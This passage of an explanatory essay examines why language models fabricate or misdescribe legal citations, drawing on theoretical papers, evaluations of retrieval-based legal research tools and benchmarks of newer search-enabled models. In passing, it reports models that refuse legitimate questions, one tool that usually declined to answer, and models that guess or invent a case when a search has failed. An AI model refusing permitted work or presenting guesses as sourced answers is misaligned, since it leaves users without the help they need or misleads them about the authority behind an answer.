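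*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives another reason why abstention may not solve the problem. To abstain in the right places, a model has to distinguish the facts it has learned from every other plausible statement, which also takes memory. The paper treats this task as a membership test, which checks whether an item belongs to a stored set, and links hallucination to the optimal use of limited space. It notes that models allowed to abstain still make confident errors and also refuse legitimate questions.

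Programmers face the same problem when they build compact lists for checking whether an item has been stored. A list that accepts every stored item needs at least log₂(1/f) bits per item to limit false acceptances to a fraction f of the items that were not stored. With 10 bits per item, it accepts about one in 1,000 of those items, so it would accept more than 600 of the roughly 640,000 possible false citations for *Mager*. With 20 bits, it would accept fewer than one on average.

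The storage needed to tell real cases from most invented ones is small compared with a language model. Suppose each decision needs 40 bits, to allow for many reporters and years and to reject most invented names. Harvard's 6.7 million decisions would then take up about 34 megabytes. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16,000 megabytes.

This rough calculation makes a strict storage limit an unlikely explanation for large models' errors about case citations. How training uses the available space probably matters more. The calculation doesn't show that a model could learn the list, because neural networks store facts less compactly than a purpose-built index, and the same weights must hold everything else the model has learned.

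### Proofs that every model must err

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, uses the theory of computation. It defines hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the correct answer, which is given by some computable function. The proof lists all the models of a given class and all the possible questions. It then constructs a function for the correct answers that differs from the first model on the first question, from the first two models on the second, and so on. Every model in the list is therefore wrong from some question onwards.

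The result covers any computable method of answering, not just next-token prediction. But it depends on counting every mismatch with the function as a hallucination. An answer of "I don't know" is a mismatch unless the function also gives that answer, yet a lawyer would not call it a fabrication.

The proof also has little bearing on citations. It constructs a function specifically to make the models fail, whereas the published decisions form a finite list that a computer can store and search. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* counts "I don't know" as a valid answer to questions beyond any practical computer, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, but a computer can look up the page number of *Mager*.

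That paper also gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 + 8, and output "I don't know" for everything else. A legal version could look up a case name and print its citation or report that it found none.

Such a program couldn't draft a brief, so the example doesn't prove that a generally useful assistant can avoid all errors, but it does show that answering questions doesn't require fabrication. The paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, though strictly this applies only to calibrated ones.

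The claim about matching text therefore holds for a well-fitted base model, but not necessarily for an assistant that has been post-trained or one that can search.

### Legal research tools with retrieval

Retrieval changes a model's input, but the model still writes one token at a time. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial products that use retrieval: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The products' makers had promoted retrieval as a remedy. One executive at Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's parent company, said it reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

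The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they couldn't choose questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion. The tests ran from March to May 2024. Legal experts graded every answer by hand, and another grader who checked a sample of 48 agreed with the original result 85.4% of the time.

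An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers without citations for their main points. Accurate answers had to be correct and properly supported.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41–42% | 25% | About 1 in 3 |
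| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without documents. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Ask Practical Law AI did well partly because it completed so few answers, and nearly half of those it completed contained a hallucination. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error.

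These rates don't measure invented cases. The paper's tables give 20 examples of hallucinations from the three products, and none involves a nonexistent decision. Westlaw's tool, for instance, cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held. The closest thing to an invented authority is a paragraph that the same tool attributed to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. Its content seems to have come from a 1996 bankruptcy decision that the search had found.

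LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations could be true in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents, even if those documents don't answer the question. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real decision from Virginia by a different judge.

The researchers also looked for the causes of errors by comparing the retrieved documents with the answers. An error could have several causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI, but only 20% of those in Westlaw's tool. Mistakes in reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the search had returned useful documents. Westlaw's tool also sometimes relied on an overruled case without naming it. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out cases marked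 as bad law. If so, a design choice hid the sources that a lawyer most needed to check.

All the products handled false premises fairly well except Ask Practical Law AI, which usually refused to answer. Schwartz's request for tolling cases may have had a false premise too. The results suggest that a model can correct a false premise instead of supplying a case to fit it.

The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't represent ordinary use, and these products have probably changed a lot since 2024. But lawyers still get into trouble using them. Demir mentions an October 2026 ruling on filings whose author took legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

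### Newer models with search

Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from the same collection and tested two newer models with and without web search. Search reduced the share of hallucinated claims from 44.8% to 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 with reasoning did not improve: its rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

The legal figures combine missing sources with sources that don't support the claim. The researchers separated the two for questions about academic research:

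| Model | Source missing or wrong | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search cut the share of bad references by about four-fifths in both models. It helped less with the content, partly because the models often couldn't open the PDFs of the papers they found. If legal questions follow the same pattern, GPT-5.2's unchanged total could reflect fewer invented cases and more misdescribed ones, but these figures aren't enough to confirm that. The models date from late 2025. The judge was also a language model, and it agreed with human graders on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content.

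The most recent evidence comes from a study of Thai statutes by Akarajaradwong and colleagues. The best model scored only 7.78 out of 10 for its legal answers, even with a search tool. Search raised the scores of 27 of the 33 models and lowered those of the other six.

A model can cite the right section of a law and still give the wrong answer if the section has since been amended. In 2014, a Thai court ruled that a woman couldn't inherit her sister's social security payment because the law didn't list siblings among the heirs. Parliament added them in 2015. A model given the current text answered that she could inherit it and cited the same section as the court, so a check that only compared section numbers would have missed the error. Across 13 open-weight models, supplying the current text of amended sections lowered scores by an average of 0.25 points.

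*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of their references to legislation. Both figures include real authorities that were misquoted. For every model, hallucination rates were lowest with a prompt labelled "FS+Law", which apparently added statute text to worked examples.

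### What an error with search can show

Adding search removed most of the bad references in answers to Fan and colleagues' research questions, even though models still wrote one token at a time. Writing this way therefore can't have caused those errors on its own. It may still contribute to the remaining errors, for instance if a model begins a sentence about a case before it has worked out what the court held.

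If the correct citation is in the retrieved text and the model writes a different one, missing training data can't explain the error, but the goal of matching text still might. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow a rule repeated throughout its training text instead of an exception in the document it retrieved. A model might replace an unusual page number with a more familiar one for the same reason, though their examples don't include such a case.

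When a tool misdescribes a holding, the cause could be a limited ability to read and reason, which is separate from its capacity to memorize citations. The tool could look up *Robers*, a real decision, so storing more page numbers would not have helped.

When an assistant invents a case after an unsuccessful search, the error is evidence mainly of how developers trained and deployed it. The model could have reported that the search found nothing, but grading answers only as right or wrong rewards a guess even then. To confirm that the search failed, researchers would need to publish the search results alongside the answer, because a total error rate doesn't separate failed searches from cases that the model found and misread.

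Developers can also stop a model from printing nonexistent citations without changing its weights. Because the model generates one token at a time, software can block any token that doesn't continue a citation in a database. After "516" in the citation of *Zicherman*, the software would allow "U.S." and block "F.3d". This rules out a false volume or page, but if every suitable continuation is blocked, the model might cite a real decision that has nothing to do with the question, much as Lexis+ AI did for Judge Wilgarten. The software would also need to let the model stop and output "no case found."
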